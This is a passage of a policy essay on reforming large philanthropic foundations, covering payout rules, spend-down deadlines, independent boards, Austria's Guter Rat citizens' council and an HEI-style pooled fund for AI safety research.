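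The bill would also have limited private foundations' use of donor-advised funds to meet their payout requirement. A transfer to such a fund would have counted only if the sponsor soon spent the money, and the foundation would have had to report what it advised the sponsor to do. Under these rules, the Musk Foundation's $25 million payment to Fidelity Charitable might have left it short of its minimum payout and subject to a penalty of nearly $7 million. Administrative pay to a founder's relatives would also no longer have counted toward the requirement.

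Donor-advised funds as a whole pay out more than a fifth of their assets each year. Ignoring investment growth, an account paying out at that rate would have less than 5% of a gift left after 14 years. The deadline would therefore mostly affect dormant accounts, the ones critics complain about.

One supporter argued in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Big Donors Like Me Want Congress to Offer Incentives* that donors get deductions for serving the common good, not for "hoarding those dollars". Others feared that the bill would reduce total giving, according to *Proposed changes affect more than donor advised funds and private foundations*, a summary by the accounting firm Crowe. That could happen if some donors give only because they can take the deduction now and decide later where the money goes. But the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Sens. Grassley and King Push Measure to Accelerate DAF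 and Foundation Giving* points out that donors would have kept their immediate savings on capital gains and estate taxes, even with the 50-year account. Those savings are large for donors whose shares cost them almost nothing.

The NonProfit Times' *Donor-Advised Funds Added To New Federal Legislation* reported that donor-advised funds held an estimated $140 billion at the time. The federal bill it covered, which never became law, would have applied only to new gifts and not to the money already in the funds.

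### Closing by a set date

Under a spend-down, the $10 billion foundation could give $710 million a year in today's money for 25 years and then close. It would give $17.7 billion in total, more than it would give over the same period at any of the fixed rates above, because it would spend its whole endowment.

The ACE Act would have encouraged new foundations to limit their lives to 25 years by waiving the 1.39% tax on investment income for those that set this limit in their founding documents. A foundation that broke this commitment would have owed all the tax it had avoided. The Gates Foundation could not have qualified for this waiver, because the limit had to be in place from the start. The bill would also have waived the tax for any foundation in a year when it paid out at least 7%.

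Neither reward would change many foundations' decisions. A $10 billion foundation that earned $500 million would save $6.95 million in tax by giving away $700 million instead of its minimum of $485.55 million. The saving is about three cents for each extra dollar given, so the waiver would mostly reward foundations that had already decided to spend more.

The record of foundations that chose to spend all their money and close is encouraging but hard to interpret. Julius Rosenwald's fund closed on time after helping to build thousands of good schools, and the Olin foundation stayed faithful to its donor. But both donors had clear aims and chose to set a closing date, so their foundations might have done well without one. A closing date also does little to make a founder answerable if he stays in charge until the end, as Gates may.

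A compulsory limit on foundations' lifespans would apply even to those whose founders never considered closing them. The Senate rejected a 40-year limit in 1969 by a wide margin, and foundations would fight one again. Charities that depend on a closing foundation need years to find other money. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Watch the Debate* adds that many people think philanthropies should keep some money in reserve for future catastrophes. That is a good reason for a few foundations to keep reserves, but not for all of them to last forever.

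### Boards that can overrule the founder

A founder who chairs the board and picks its members faces no check from inside the foundation. Congress could require that most directors of a very large foundation not be the founder's relatives, employees or co-investors.

Independent seats alone aren't enough. At the Gates Foundation, for example, Gates appoints the independent members and can rewrite the rules. An effective law would also give independent directors fixed terms, stop the founder from removing them or single-handedly changing the rules, and require someone other than the founder to choose them. If the directors chose their own successors, the board would be free of the founder but accountable to nobody, as at Ford. One way around this is to let outsiders veto new trustees, as Rockefeller offered in 1911.

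Even independent directors can lose a dispute with a founder whom staff and investors support, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Donors' strongest objection is that they would give less, or use an LLC instead, if they had to give up control, and some probably would.

A limit on founders is compatible with the independence from investors that Eldar and Ørberg propose. Two of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors have no seat on the company's board, and a majority would require six.

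### Selling shares without losing control

A foundation that depends on one company can lose much of its money in a year. American foundations already have a duty of prudence, which Eldar and Ørberg describe as requiring diversified investments. A stricter rule could require a foundation to sell most of its founder's stock by a set date.

Eldar and Ørberg argue for caution because a charity that controls a strong brand or a maker of essential medicines may get steady income even in a recession, when other investments and donations fall. But Novo Holdings lost a third of its assets in 2025 despite patents and a famous name.

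A charity such as the OpenAI Foundation holds shares both to fund its work and to influence what the company does. The clothing company Patagonia has separated these two functions. One nonprofit receives its profits and spends them on environmental causes, while a purpose trust, which exists to serve a stated aim, has the power to manage the company. Patagonia did this for tax reasons, according to Eldar and Ørberg.

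A similar split at an AI company would let one charity sell its shares and spend the money, while a second body with no shares kept the power to appoint directors and stop a dangerous release. The second body would need a guaranteed budget so that the company could not deny it the money to hire staff. Investors would probably resist, because they could no longer count on the people in control to care about the share price.

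### Duties for public charities and LLCs

Congress could apply a payout rule to any charity that holds billions of dollars of one company's stock, whatever its tax category. A 2% rate on the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would require about $3.3 billion a year, more than three times what the foundation had approved in 2026 by early December. The charity might have trouble selling unlisted shares every year, so the rule could let it give shares directly to other charities or average its payments over several years.

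A less obvious part of the ACE Act would have made it harder for a charity with a few rich donors to qualify as public. At present, a gift from a donor-advised fund generally counts in full as public support, because the fund's sponsor is a public charity. The OpenAI Foundation might one day need about $200 million a year in public support to offset interest on its investments, and one billionaire could supply all of it through such a fund. The bill would have treated all anonymous gifts from donor-advised funds as coming from one person, so only a small part of their total would have counted.

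LLCs are harder to regulate, because they have no tax exemption that Congress could take away. A law could require any LLC that publicly sets aside shares for charitable purposes to report its sales of those shares and its grants each year. Owners would object that they are spending their own taxed money, and they might win in court. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors, because it burdened freedom of association. The LLC rule would cover grants rather than donors, but it would face a similar challenge.

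### More lawyers and more people who can sue

Attorneys general can correct charities but have few staff to do it. Cindy Lott and colleagues found in 2016 that state charity offices nationwide had the equivalent of about 355 full-time staff, and that nearly a third of the offices had the equivalent of less than one.

Congress could fund more state charity regulators with the existing 1.39% tax on foundations' investment income. If foundations' $1.27 trillion of assets earned 5%, the tax would raise about $880 million a year. A tenth of that would pay for 440 people at $200,000 each, more than doubling the states' staff. California's agreement with OpenAI instead makes the charity pay for the experts who examine it, which works for one very large charity but could ruin a small one.

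More staff would help attorneys general with cases as large as OpenAI's, but not with cases like Hershey's, where the attorney general had enough power and used it to protect local jobs. Some charities will also oppose stronger enforcement because they fear that an attorney general from the other party would investigate them.

Letting beneficiaries sue would provide a check when officials do nothing, but weak cases could consume money meant for charity. In England and Wales, people with an interest in a charity can sue if the Charity Commission or a court agrees. California's attorney general can let a private person sue on the state's behalf. Both systems filter out hopeless cases, although an official who doesn't want to act may also refuse to let anyone else sue.

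Giving beneficiaries standing to sue works best for a charity whose beneficiaries are identifiable, such as the pupils of a school. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so the same rule would let anyone sue it. In either case, a court could enforce the charity's purposes but could not correct a lawful grant that was foolish.

### Evaluations that arrive in time

Independent evaluations can expose foolish grants, but RAND's findings on the Gates Foundation's teacher ratings came out after most states had adopted similar policies. Under a better rule, the foundation would set aside money for an evaluation at the start, let an outside body choose the evaluator, and fix a publication date before asking governments to adopt the idea.

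This would cost a few per cent of a large programme's budget and would delay good ideas as well as bad ones. It would suit basic research poorly, because useful results may take ten years to appear. Foundation staff may also choose projects that are easy to measure. A board could still ignore the results unless the law or its own rules required it to respond publicly.

### Marlene Engelhorn's citizens' council

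Marlene Engelhorn, an heir to the family behind the German chemical company BASF, let 50 residents of Austria decide how to give away €25 million. The project was called Guter Rat für Rückverteilung, or Good Council for Redistribution.

Haselmayer (2024) describes how the research firm Foresight selected the members of the Guter Rat in *Auswahl der Mitglieder des Guten Rats*. Foresight drew 10,000 people aged 16 or over at random from the national register of residents, and Engelhorn's organisers invited them by post. Some thought the letter was a fraud, but 1,424 signed up, nearly three times as many as expected. University graduates were about six times as likely to volunteer as people who had left school at the minimum age.

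A simple lottery among the volunteers would have produced a well-educated council, so Foresight matched the members to the population on nine characteristics, including income, education, country of birth and whether they thought Austria's distribution of wealth was fair. The final group differed from the population by an average of 1.5 percentage points per measure.

The members met for six weekends in Salzburg between March and June 2024. They each received €1,200 per weekend, plus travel, childcare and interpreters. Austria's official climate assembly paid €100 per weekend. The members' pay came to about €360,000 in total. Engelhorn had moved the €25 million to a trust account before they started, so she could not take it back if she disliked their choices. The members could not fund political parties, businesses, or any group that was unconstitutional or hostile to human life and dignity,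 but were otherwise unrestricted.

They gave the money to 77 organisations, in most cases over several years, according to BBC's *Citizens group decides fate of heiress' fortune*. The average grant was about €325,000. The largest, €1.6 million, went to a nature conservation federation, and the smallest, €40,000, went to reporting on climate data. CBS News' *She asked 50 strangers* lists among the recipients women's shelters, an association for deaf people, inclusive football clubs and groups that campaign against inequality, such as the Tax Justice Network.

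The best evidence on how the council worked is *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung* (Haselmayer and Schindler 2024), an evaluation that the council commissioned. Of the 39 members who answered the final survey, 37 thought the council was good or very good, and about six in ten had changed their minds at least partly because of the discussions. About a fifth thought some members had too much influence. The 11 members who did not answer may have been less happy with the council.

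Ten members gave more mixed accounts in interviews. One complained that people had begun to trade support for each other's projects as the decisions got closer. Another said a dominant man had pushed through grants to organisations that had little to do with the group's subject, while tired colleagues went along. A third, from the same group, thought nobody had dominated it. Two members fought hard for a project that the rest of their group doubted, and the group settled on a much smaller grant.

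Engelhorn gave up the choice of recipients but still chose the subject. The members did not pick the experts who taught them about wealth, and about 40% would at least partly have liked to hear other experts. This probably affected the results less than it might have, because 97% of the members who answered the question favoured a wealth tax before the first meeting.

The council shows that ordinary people can give away a large sum sensibly in three months. It is less clear that the council was accountable, because its members answered to no voters and it will have disbanded long before anyone knows whether their grants worked. It would also be hard to copy on the scale of the AI fortunes. A fund that gave away $3.5 billion a year, or 5% of $70 billion, would need about 130 such councils every year. One council could instead set broad priorities and let specialists choose the projects, which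 would also suit technical research better.

### Several people with separate budgets

Dividing a donor's money among several evaluators, each of whom allocates a share alone, would reduce the donor's influence. Suppose a single committee has a 30% chance of backing a good but unpopular project. If five evaluators each have the same chance and decide independently, the project has an 83% chance of getting money from at least one.

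The same arithmetic also makes bad projects more likely to be funded. An idea so risky that each evaluator has only a 10% chance of backing it has a 41% chance of being funded. The method therefore suits research whose failure would waste money, but not work that could do serious harm.

The calculation also holds only if the evaluators are independent. Evaluators who know each other and read the same reports will often reject the same people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses several recommenders, but it withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth. A donor who picks the evaluators and can reject their choices gives up little control.

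### How carmakers paid for research on pollution

Research on a donor's own industry needs stronger protection from the donor's influence, because the results may cost the donor money. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American nonprofit founded in 1980, studies the effects of air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry typically fund the institute in balanced amounts, according to the institute's *HEI Sponsors*. The sponsors don't choose the researchers. One expert committee selects the studies, a separate one reviews the results, and HEI publishes them whatever they show.

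Its most famous test was the Six Cities study, in which researchers at Harvard followed more than 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993) reported that, after allowing for smoking and other risks, people in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, died at a rate 26% higher than people in the cleanest, Portage in Wisconsin. The EPA relied heavily on this result when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

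Industry groups demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality. HEI arranged for an outside team to examine the records instead. The team compared a sample of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates and found two wrong dates of death and two wrong causes among 250 deaths. It also found a programming error that had cut off part of the follow-up in five of the cities. Correcting the error added 14 deaths and about 1% more observation time. The team then reproduced almost all of the original figures, including the 26%.

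This is good evidence that joint funding can work, because carmakers helped pay for a check that confirmed findings against their interests. HEI has continued to publish unwelcome results. A later study of 68.5 million older Americans found a higher risk of death even where pollution was below the legal limit, according to RNRF's *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects at Air Pollution Levels*.

*The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* found that the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds helped design and run a study of second-hand smoke in 16 American cities to prevent limits on smoking at work, and never clearly disclosed how much it was involved. The study's researchers combined data from workplaces that restricted smoking with data from workplaces that didn't, which made exposure at work look low.

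HEI's reanalysis appeared only in 2000, three years after the EPA had set its standard, and it didn't end the argument. Harvard Magazine (2018) reports that EPA administrator Scott Pruitt had revived complaints about "secret science", although a 2017 Harvard study had already supported the original conclusion using Medicare records, which are much more public. An independent check persuades people who are willing to accept the result, but determined opponents can still demand another.

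### A similar fund for AI research

A pooled fund for AI research could take money from several companies, their investors and governments, and let a board with no ties to any of them choose the recipients. Researchers would have less reason to please any single donor, because they would not depend on one.

The mix of donors' interests matters more than the number of donors. HEI's two main sponsors have different interests, so each has a reason to object if the other interferes. A pool of Anthropic's staff and early investors would have thousands of donors who all gain from the same share price. Adding OpenAI and Google would help, since rivals would notice research that favoured one of them, but all three might prefer studies that make strict regulation look unnecessary. Governments would therefore have to pay a large share, although they spend fairly little on AI safety now. A hostile government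 could withdraw its share, and HEI has the same weakness.

AI companies' voluntary contributions to joint funding have been small. A levy on the largest developers would raise more money and make it harder for them to threaten to stop paying. The developers would probably oppose it, and some researchers would refuse the money because it came from the companies they study.

Whatever the source of its money, the fund could protect researchers by promising grants for several years and transferring all the money to an independent trustee at the start, as Engelhorn did. The donor could not then cancel a payment to punish an unwelcome finding. The trustee could stop a grant only for fraud or failure to do the work, so the fund would have to keep paying for some honest projects that had clearly failed.

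The trustee should receive cash, because a three-year grant paid in AI shares could lose most of its value before the second year. Even then, a bankrupt donor's estate may demand the money back, as FTX's estate did.
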